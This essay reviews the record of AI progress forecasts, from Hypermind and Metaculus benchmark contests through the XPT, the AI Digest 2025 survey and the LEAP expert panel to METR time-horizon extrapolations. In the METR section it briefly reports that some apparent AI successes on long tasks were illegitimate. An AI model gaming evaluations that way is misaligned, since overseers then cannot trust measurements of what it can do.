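Chance also affected the size of the MATH error. Google published Minerva's score on June 30, 2022, the last day that counted. The previous record was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high if Google had published a day later. The forecasters would still have missed on MMLU, but the MATH question probably would not have become a well-known example of a failed forecast.

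### The second year

Steinhardt urged other machine learning researchers to put forecasts on record, and in July 2022 he published his own for June 2023. *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) describes the one-hour session with his research group that produced them. For MATH, the group first extended past progress in a straight line, which gave 85%. Scores on other benchmarks had often slowed after an early jump, so they then assumed 60% of the earlier speed, which gave 71%.

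They then listed specific ways to improve on Minerva, which attempts each problem many times and submits its most common answer. A smaller version of the model found a correct solution within 256 attempts on at least 68% of problems, about 25 percentage points more than it got right by submitting its most common answer. A better way to choose among the attempts could therefore raise the score a lot. Steinhardt thought the most likely total gain from better selection, more training data and better step-by-step reasoning was 21 points, which again gave 71%. He allowed a 12% chance of no significant progress. He then raised his median to 73% because the median on Metaculus was 74%.

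| | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind median, July 2022 | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt's median, July 2022 | 73% | 82% |
| Metaculus median, July 2022 | 74% | about 82% |
| Result, June 30, 2023 | 69.6% | 86.4% |

OpenAI's GPT-4 achieved both results, with extra training for MATH. The MATH score fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast and the MMLU score at the 66th. Over many questions, a well-calibrated forecaster's results should spread evenly across the percentiles. Two results near the middle are consistent with good calibration, but also with intervals that were much too wide.

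The MATH result also depended on the rules. The OpenAI paper that reported 69.6% included a method that scored about 10 points higher, but that method was trained on data the rules excluded. Counting it would have put the score above Steinhardt's median instead of below it. By August 2023, GPT-4 had reached 84.3% with a tool for running code, and readers of Steinhardt's post argued about whether this should count on a test that people take without a calculator.

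Hypermind's forecasters did reasonably well on MATH but were far off on MMLU for the second year running. Steinhardt had warned in July 2022 that their MMLU median looked too low. Combining the strengths of two existing models would already have given about 74.2%, more than the forecasters expected for a year later. One participant blamed less informed traders and a display of current scores that may have pulled forecasts down, and wondered whether some forecasts dated from 2021 and had never changed. The same participant had stayed out of the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's score months before the public did, which meant that outsiders were partly trying to predict a result that already existed.

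Steinhardt ranked Metaculus slightly ahead of himself, followed by AI experts and then superforecasters from another 2022 tournament, with Hypermind last. The experts' and superforecasters' places were provisional because they had forecast scores for 2024, which was still in the future. Steinhardt compared their forecasts with Metaculus forecasts for 2024 made a year later. These gave a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 50% chance that the MMLU score would. For the AI experts, the chances were 15% and 30%. A well-set 95th percentile should leave a 5% chance, so both groups looked too cautious, but this test relied on forecasts from Metaculus, which was also being ranked. Steinhardt was also responsible for ruling on unclear results in a contest he had entered, which he called "a bit sketchy".

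Sarma and colleagues take the two years as evidence that machine learning researchers had improved while superforecasters kept underestimating progress. The evidence that researchers improved is weak, because Steinhardt judged them differently each year. In the first year, he relied on his own earlier expectations and hallway conversations. In the second, he judged his own published forecast and those of experts who had signed up for a tournament. He suggests that experts who volunteer forecasts may be more accurate than those who don't, and that people think harder about a formal prediction with money attached.

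Metaculus's first place is based on only two questions. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, looked at a larger set that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, had commissioned in 2019. Of the 111 questions, 69 had clear answers by June 2023. On about 70% of these, Metaculus did better than a forecast that treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely. On a scale where that uninformed forecast scores zero and higher is better, Metaculus averaged only 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. Having more forecasters or a shorter wait for the answer did not make the forecasts more accurate.

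Prieto also found that the forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers, so the tournament as a whole showed no bias. Some of the measures other than benchmark scores have little to do with AI progress. For example, the supercomputers in one ranking mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of new papers over six months depends on conference deadlines. Still, the results don't show that forecasters underestimate everything about AI.

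### Domain experts and superforecasters

Steinhardt's experts and superforecasters came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, first alone and then in teams, with rewards for accuracy and persuasive arguments. According to a post by Bridget Williams and the institute, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but this must be a mistake, because Williams reports that 89 superforecasters completed the opening survey.

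The organizers recruited experts partly through groups that work on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). The experts were therefore probably more worried about such risks than their colleagues, and perhaps more inclined to expect rapid AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute says that 38 short-term questions had known outcomes by mid-2025. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability that each group of forecasters had given to the actual outcome on four AI questions. QuALITY tests whether a model can answer questions about long passages of text.

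| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better on all four, but neither group did well. A forecast of 8.6% for the olympiad result would have a Brier score of 0.84, and a forecast of 2.3% would score 0.95, both far worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. The results support Steinhardt's provisional ranking of the two groups.

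Some of the experts' lead may have come from hearing sooner about Minerva's result, which appeared at about the time the first round of forecasts was due. In that round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, five points above what Minerva had already scored. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament, and at least one participant cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning against underestimating progress. Argument alone seems to have had less effect, at least on the larger questions. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did little to bring the two groups' views of long-term threats closer.

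Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Which group did better depended on the subject. On climate technology, both expected more progress than occurred, but the superforecasters were closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the domain experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tons that year, against forecasts of 320,000 from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts.

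In both fields, the experts expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Specialists may tend to be optimistic about technology in their own field, so the AI experts' better results may not come entirely from a better understanding of AI. With only a few questions in each field, it is hard to say how much of the difference this optimism explains.

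The institute also compared the participants with two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat either rule over the 38 questions, though they were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits such rules, but assuming no change would have been useless for predicting MATH scores. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

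LEAP's organizers hope to learn whether accurate short-term forecasters hold distinctive long-range views. The XPT offers early evidence that they do not, since the correlations between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk were all close to zero. At least in this group, a good record on questions about the next three years gave almost no guidance about whose estimates for 2100 to trust. More XPT questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

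### The AI Digest survey for 2025

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited anyone to forecast AI progress during 2025. The survey covered five benchmarks related to AI research, the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its models, company revenue and public concern. It drew 421 participants, and Epoch AI analyzed the results. The last column below covers only the respondents who also gave an 80% interval.

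| Question | Value at the start | Median forecast | Result for 2025 | 80% intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| FrontierMath (very hard math) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking skill) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
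| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | 73% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches a solution by human experts. The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, while scores were lower than forecast on SWE-bench Verified and higher on OSWorld and Cybench. The forecast intervals were roughly the right width for the benchmarks, unlike those on Hypermind in 2021, but much too narrow for revenue.

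Some of the scores in the table are uncertain. Epoch AI first reported 66.3% for OSWorld and later corrected it to 72.6%, which turned a fairly close forecast into a clear underestimate. OSWorld's tasks change continually, and a tenth of them depend on live websites, so scores from different months may not be comparable. The RE-Bench result is the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and an untested rival model might have scored higher.

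The respondents' written reasons help explain the large error on Cybench. Many thought AI companies would hesitate to publish a high score on a hacking test because it would attract scrutiny. Others stressed how hard the tasks were but did not extrapolate the trend. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents knew that companies were competing for the top score and expected it to keep rising quickly until it approached the maximum.

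The benchmark questions became easier partway through the survey, when OpenAI announced o3. On FrontierMath, o3 raised the best score from 2% to about 24%, more than half of the gain over the table's whole period. On SWE-bench Verified, it raised the best score from 55% to 71.7%, nearly two-thirds of the gain. According to the AI Futures Project, which helped to run the survey, 138 people on the final leaderboard answered before the announcement and 275 after it. The forecasts in the table therefore come mostly from people who already knew about a large part of the progress they were predicting.

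Forecasts for FrontierMath rose quickly after o3 was announced. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median afterward was about 10% above it. The combined forecast of 40% was nearly perfect, partly by luck, because the two groups' errors offset each other.

The revenue forecast started from a figure that was too low. The $4.7 billion baseline included an August 2024 estimate for OpenAI, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. This only partly explains the miss, because many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8. The respondents expected unusually fast AI progress but greatly underestimated what customers would pay for it. They also expected public concern to grow much more than it did.

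They had little success with OpenAI's own risk ratings. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the company would raise its rating for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy (a model's ability to act and improve itself without human control) and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score of these forecasts is

((0.60 − 1)² + (0.65 − 1)² + (0.30 − 1)²) / 3 ≈ 0.26

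which is slightly worse than always answering 50%. A fourth question, about persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped that category. Three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill, but most of the error came from the weapons question. Many respondents had doubted that a language model could give a novice real help in making such a weapon.

### Virology tests and laboratory work

Specialists in biology made a similar mistake. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The institute asked them when AI would match the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting virus experiments. Most said after 2030. In April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute and SecureBio,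 a biosecurity organization, found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched that team.

This error also affects how to read the study's risk estimates. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. The experts had treated such a match as a possibility for the 2030s, so their answers suggest that they should have been considerably more worried in 2025 than the 0.3% estimate implied.

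A later experiment gives a reason to be cautious about that conclusion. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks related to making a virus. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Before the results were known, 77 forecasters predicted what share of each group would complete all three core tasks.

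| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters had underestimated how well a model would do on a written virology test, but they then overestimated how much models would help beginners in the laboratory. The models of mid-2025 could answer questions about fixing failed experiments, but apparently could not make up for a beginner's lack of practice. After learning the results, forecasters cut their median prediction for the group with language models to 7% for a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030.

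The superforecasters were closest this time and the virologists furthest off. The samples were small and the differences between groups were not statistically significant, but the pattern fits the XPT. Superforecasters tend to expect less change than specialists do, so which group looks better depends on how much changes. Neither result is good evidence that one group understands AI better.

### Whether forecasters improved

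The errors are easier to compare when the expected gain is given as a share of the actual gain. In 2021, for example, Hypermind forecasters expected the MATH score to rise 5.8 points, from 6.9% to 12.7%. It rose 43.4 points, so they foresaw 13% of the gain. A figure above 100% means that forecasters expected more progress than occurred. The figures for the AI Digest survey use the scores from before o3.

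| Forecasters | Benchmark and target year | Share of the gain they expected |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | MATH, 2022 | 13% |
| Hypermind | MMLU, 2022 | 24% |
| Hypermind | MATH, 2023 | 72% |
| Hypermind | MMLU, 2023 | 26% |
| Metaculus | MATH, 2023 | 123% |
| Metaculus | MMLU, 2023 | about 77% |
| AI Digest survey | Cybench, 2025 | 57% |
| AI Digest survey | OSWorld, 2025 | 74% |
| AI Digest survey | RE-Bench, 2025 | 94% |
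| AI Digest survey | FrontierMath, 2025 | 98% |
| AI Digest survey | SWE-bench Verified, 2025 | 127% |

Forecasts for 2025 were clearly closer to the actual scores than those for 2022. But the Metaculus forecasts of July 2022, made several months before ChatGPT, were already about as good as those in the 2025 survey. If forecasters learned from a surprise, it was probably Minerva's jump on MATH rather than ChatGPT. Hypermind's forecasts are the closest thing to a repeated test of the same crowd. In the second year, after Minerva's jump, they were much more accurate on MATH but hardly more accurate on MMLU.

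The choice of forecasters affects the forecast. In July 2022 Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU was 72.5% and Metaculus's was about 82%, for the same benchmark on the same date. The gap of nearly 10 points is half as large as the rise in MMLU scores over the following year. Differences in software and prizes may explain some of the gap, but forecasters on both sites had access to the same information about public models.

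AI Digest found its respondents mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X. Nearly three-quarters reported some professional or academic experience with AI, but most of those had five years or less. Their median date for HLMI was 2030, 12 years earlier than the median AI Impacts got from researchers in December 2024 using a nearly identical definition. A group that expects rapid progress will look good at forecasting when progress is rapid, regardless of its skill.

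One survey result counts against this explanation. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than the others, but they were no more accurate. Those with later dates scored slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance. Expecting human-level AI very soon therefore doesn't explain why the forecasts were good. However, 90% of respondents expected HLMI by 2040, so the comparison is within a fairly optimistic group and can't show how more typical researchers would have done.

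The benchmarks differ too. In 2021 the best score on MATH was very low and few people had seriously tried to raise it, so one new method could multiply the record. By the end of 2024, many companies were competing on tests such as SWE-bench Verified and publishing new scores every few months, which gave forecasters a trend to extend. Forecasts also can't fall as far short when the current score is already high. In a longer-range forecast, the Hypermind crowd predicted in 2021 that the top score on MATH would be 52% in June 2025. By then the best models were answering more than 97% of a 500-problem subset correctly.

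Forecasters probably learned from early surprises to expect larger gains, but the people sampled later were also more optimistic from the start and had better data. A fair test of whether forecasters learned would put similar questions to the same people every year, as the LEAP panel has begun to do. The AI Futures Project and AI Digest ran another open survey for 2026, which closed on January 25 and again covers benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion. If enough people answered in both years, the results could show, once 2026 is over, whether individuals have become more accurate.

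## A panel of experts asked the same questions again

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the members of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) roughly once a month and plans to continue for at least three years. By July 2026 it had completed ten surveys, which it calls waves. In Wave 8, in spring 2026, it repeated a question from Wave 1 for the first time. Both experts and superforecasters predicted a larger impact from AI than they had nine months earlier.

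### Who answers, and how often

The 339 experts in the first three waves were 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry and 68 economists. Murphy and colleagues looked for people policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited researchers and staff at leading AI companies. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public, most of whom had put a lot of effort into the institute's earlier studies.

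Each wave has five or six questions. Panelists give a probability, a single estimate or three percentiles, depending on the question, and explain their reasoning in writing. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year and superforecasters $1,000, plus prizes for accuracy.

The average forecast in a series of one-off surveys can change just because different people respond. Suppose ten people expect some capability in 2040 and ten expect it in 2060, for an average of 2050. If five newcomers who say 2040 replace five of the second group, the average falls to 2045. LEAP can compare each person's new answer with their old one, so turnover can't produce this kind of change. But if the panel was unusual from the start, its average forecasts may still be too early or too late.

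There are some signs that the panel was unusual. Only 280 of the roughly 4,000 people on the institute's recruitment lists (7%) took part, though a monthly commitment is much more to ask than one questionnaire. Of the experts who responded, 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited. That movement tries to do the most good with limited resources and includes many people worried about AI. Employees of leading AI labs made up 18% of those invited but 8% of respondents, and they are also underrepresented in the AI Impacts surveys.

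Murphy and colleagues corrected for these differences by giving some respondents more weight than others, and their main results barely changed. Weighting can't correct for traits that nobody measured, such as a particular interest in forecasting. The mix of professions seems to matter little, because the four groups of experts gave similar forecasts, but experts within each group disagreed widely. On the questions where total variation could be broken down, about half came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

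### Changes between Wave 1 and Wave 8

In the repeated question, panelists forecast how important AI will be by 2040 on statistician Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10, the highest mentioned, is comparable to the rise of humans. Each panelist divides 100% probability among the levels, and their expected level is the average of the levels, weighted by these probabilities.

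The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of people who had completed both waves.

| Group | Expected level, summer 2025 | Expected level, April to May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A rise of 0.20 is modest, equivalent to every expert moving 20 percentage points of probability up by one level. The share of experts who thought Level 8 most likely grew from 38% to 53%, and the most common choice among superforecasters moved from Level 7 to Level 8. But the average probability that experts gave to Level 9 or above was 32% in Wave 1 and 35% in Wave 8, counting everyone who answered each time.

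Most people (74%) stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, and only slightly more of the rest moved up than down. Even so, the average change is unlikely to be due to chance. If individual changes roughly follow a bell curve, these figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.9 levels. For the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the standard error of the average would then be 0.9 / √264 ≈ 0.06 levels. Their average change was at least 0.20 levels, more than three times as large.

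The passage of time doesn't explain the rise either. The question has a fixed deadline of 2040, and nine months without a transformative event would normally lower the chance of one by then. Panelists can see one another's results, so some superforecasters may have moved toward the experts, and the gap between the two groups shrank from 0.36 to 0.17. This doesn't fully explain the rise, because the experts' forecasts also went up, when convergence alone should have lowered them.

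Attrition is harder to rule out. The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, then by 4% before the third. The 264 people in the comparison are about two-thirds of the 399 experts and superforecasters who took part in the early waves. If those who left were less impressed by recent progress than those who stayed, the original panel's views changed less than the table shows.

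### Dates for general AI

In Wave 8, panelists also answered questions about the institute's version of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a commercial system that outperforms strong professionals at non-physical work for at most five times the cost. They gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. They then predicted the year this would happen, assuming that it does.

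The median expert gave an 80% chance before 2100 and a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. The institute's headline says experts expect AGI "by 2050", but that date leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't arrive this century. If the median answers are treated as one person's forecast, the overall chance by 2050 is

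0.80 × 0.50 = 40%

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.50 / 0.80 = 62.5%. Drawing a straight line between the answers for 2050 and 2065 puts that date at about 2057.

This is 15 years later than the 2042 date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in AI Impacts' 2024 survey, which is odd because HLMI includes physical tasks and has to be cheaper than human workers. The LEAP target is harder in two other respects, since the system has to be on sale, whereas HLMI only has to be feasible, and a majority of the panel has to recognize it. Those conditions might add a few years but seem unlikely to add 15, so much of the gap probably comes from who was asked or how the question was framed. LEAP had not repeated any question before Wave 8, so there is no earlier AGI date from the same panel to show whether its members had changed their forecasts.

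### Results that caught up with the forecasts

Some of the panel's shorter-range forecasts soon looked too low. In Wave 4, held in November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The problem set changes over time and may get harder, but the forecast is for the highest score, so the 2026 result can't be lower than 33%.

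A reader's comment under the institute's post makes the jump look less dramatic. The set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 therefore added two to the number that any model had solved. With so few problems, luck matters too. For a model that solves five of 15, a 95% interval for its underlying success rate runs from about 12% to 62%. The experts' forecast of the score was still far off, since they expected only about 27% of the gain that occurred. Some panelists had expected much more, and a quarter of superforecasters predicted at least 60% by 2030.

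The evidence on task length is less clear. When Wave 8 opened on April 20, 2026, METR's longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

That was still below the experts' median, so it didn't prove the forecast wrong. But one model had achieved 84% of the gain they expected for the whole period, with more than seven months left. A few panelists may have answered after the result came out, which would make the forecast look slightly better than it was.

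The panel's date for eight-hour tasks is harder to defend. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between April and December implies a doubling about every seven months, which would make eight-hour tasks possible by autumn 2027. But the median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. The experts may have expected progress to slow sharply after 2026, or many may have answered the two questions without comparing them.

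Wave 2 asked about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, only one of which had been solved. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve another, or help substantially, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%. In November 2026, little more than a year after the survey, a proof made with AI settled one of the problems, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. A forecast of 60% gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16, while one below 30% scores worse than 0.49. One event can't show whether 60% was too low, but few people who give an event a 60% chance of happening by 2040 expect it by 2026.

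All these errors are in the same direction as those in the early benchmark forecasts. In the 2022 tournament and in LEAP's first waves, superforecasters tended to expect less progress than experts. By Wave 8, they gave earlier dates than experts for both AGI and eight-hour tasks, though they still expected slightly less impact by 2040.

### The vote on "rapid progress"

The most disputed LEAP result comes from a Wave 1 question that described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) summarizes it, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched reality. The average answers were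 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. The white paper initially presented these predicted vote shares as the probabilities of the scenarios.

Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, spotted the problem. A fuller analysis came from titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. A vote share depends on what will happen and also on how well the panel will judge it. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of rapid progress is *p*, that a share *a* of the panel will vote "rapid" if it happens, and that a share *b* will do so if it doesn't. The expected vote share is

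*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

With a 23% chance of rapid progress, *a* = 90% and *b* = 20%, the expected share is 36%. The calculation also works in reverse, and an answer of 23% fits very different beliefs.

| Share voting "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share voting "rapid" if it is not | Chance of rapid progress implied by an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
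| 60% | 5% | 33% |

The best answer for a given belief depends on the scoring rule. LEAP penalizes squared error, so a forecaster should give the average of the possible vote shares. If it penalized absolute error, the forecaster in the first example should instead answer 20%, the share they think most likely.

titotal doubts that many panelists worked any of this out. The question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end of what the numbers meant. One superforecaster, David Mathers, said he had misread it. Some people probably gave vote shares and others gave probabilities, so the average has no single clear meaning.

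The institute corrected the text within weeks. The white paper now says that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" progress most resembles the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, a co-author, defended the question's design by arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so a direct question about the scenarios could not be scored. He said that asking experts to predict the panel's votes gives a result that can be counted, and lets a panelist who will say "rapid" whatever happens make a useful prediction about everyone else. Karger added that each of the paper's five main findings had several pieces of evidence behind it.

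Karger is probably right about the main findings. In the later AGI forecasts, for example, experts also expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies do. Those forecasts also depend on the panel's future judgment, but they give the probability of a majority, which is easier to interpret than a predicted percentage of votes. titotal accepts that scoring matters and suggests asking two questions, one about the chance of each scenario and one about how the panel will vote. This would take panelists little time and remove most of the confusion.

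Bouchard also objected to the scenarios. The white paper describes slow progress as a plateau near current capabilities, but its slow scenario includes household robots that can load a dishwasher, slowly and with occasional help. Metaculus didn't expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. Someone who saw this as the slowest option might raise their expectations to fit the scale. Connacher Murphy, the white paper's lead author, replied that panelists only had to pick the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and agreed that the report should have said so. That answers the objection that the scale left out slower progress, but people's estimates often shift toward whatever options a survey offers, and only a test with different scenarios would show whether that happened here.

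In waves 9 and 10, from May to July 2026, panelists predicted what would follow if progress turned out to be slow or rapid, rather than predicting votes on which scenario had come true. The median expert expected US life expectancy in 2100 to be 85 years after slow progress and 95 after rapid progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. The institute also reports median chances of 2% after slow progress and 10% after rapid progress for an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

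Combining such answers into one overall forecast requires knowing how likely each scenario is, which the Wave 1 question didn't establish. With the moderate scenario left out for simplicity, a 4% chance of rapid progress would put the overall risk of catastrophe at 2.3%, and a 33% chance would put it at 4.6%. Both are compatible with the panel's 23%.

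## Forecasters who publish each revision of their dates

Some forecasters publish dates under their own names and explain each change. The most detailed record comes from the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. Until August 2026, their main evidence was METR's time horizon.

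### Extrapolating the time horizon

To estimate a time horizon, METR records how long human experts take on a range of software tasks. It then runs a model on the same tasks and finds the task length at which the model's success rate falls to 50% or 80%. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, the original study combined three sets of tasks. The shortest tasks were steps that take a programmer a few seconds, and the longest were research problems that take a full working day. This range let one chart cover six years of models, from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

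If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, its future value is

horizon = starting value × 2^(months elapsed / doubling time)

Suppose AI could replace a company's programmers once it completes tasks that take a person a full working year, or about 2,000 hours, with 80% success. METR's best figure in April 2026 was 1.5 hours, which would have to double about 10.4 times to reach 2,000. That would take 42 months, until October 2029, if the figure doubled every four months, or 57 months, until January 2031, if it doubled every 5.5 months.

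METR's first estimate of the doubling time was seven months, which would push the date to 2032. In early 2026 it added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and the recent doubling time then looked closer to four months. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, because companies can't keep expanding reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) as rapidly as they had been once it takes up much of their computing power.

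The starting value is uncertain too. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's range for the horizon at 80% success as 50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes, which shifts the final date by about seven months at the faster doubling time. The choice of success rate matters more. At 50% success the best horizon was about 12 hours, which would make the date for the year-long task a year earlier. METR's reviewers also found that at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate, so the figures for long tasks are somewhat inflated.

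Nobody knows what horizon is long enough. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wondered whether one month at 80% success would be enough or whether a horizon of 100 years was needed. His median was three years, and Lifland's was about 125 years. The table shows how many months after April 2026 AI would reach several possible required horizons. In the last column, the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, so *n* doublings take 4 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months.

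| Required horizon at 80% success | Doublings needed | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doublings that speed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 6.8 | 37 | 27 | 20 |
| One working year | 10.4 | 57 | 42 | 27 |
| Three working years | 12.0 | 66 | 48 | 29 |
| 125 working years | 17.3 | 95 | 69 | 34 |

If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, using Lifland's requirement instead of a one-year horizon adds more than two years to the forecast. If growth speeds up, the change adds only seven months, because the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. Two forecasters who agree on every measurement so far can therefore still predict dates that are years apart.

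METR's researchers argue that growth in AI's time horizon must eventually speed up if AI matches experts at everything. In a passage quoted on the blog emptysqua.re, they reason that such a system could do tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite. A physicist who commented on the AI Futures Project's blog disagreed, arguing that chess programs play far better than any human but don't solve infinitely long puzzles, and that a horizon of ten years would exceed the programming one person does in a career. Kokotajlo prefers to assume accelerating growth but accepted that assuming steady growth and a lower horizon requirement was also reasonable. The two views can give similar dates.

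The trend also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check than on METR's tasks. Its author had expected a factor of four. A factor of 20 is more than four doublings, so an extrapolation from the easily checked tasks would give a date about a year and a half earlier. On typical work inside AI companies, the horizon seems to be only a third to a half as long as on METR's tasks. All of these tasks provide little evidence about jobs outside software, which is why Second Thoughts objects to reading a date for general AI directly from METR's chart.

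### The AI Futures Project's changes of date

The group has used four milestones, and its dates are comparable only within each one.

- A superhuman coder matches the output a leading AI company would get from 30 copies of each of its programmers, all as good as the best one and working 30 times as fast.
- An automated coder is good enough that the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.
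- With a superhuman AI researcher, the company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.
- A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group uses this as its definition of AGI.

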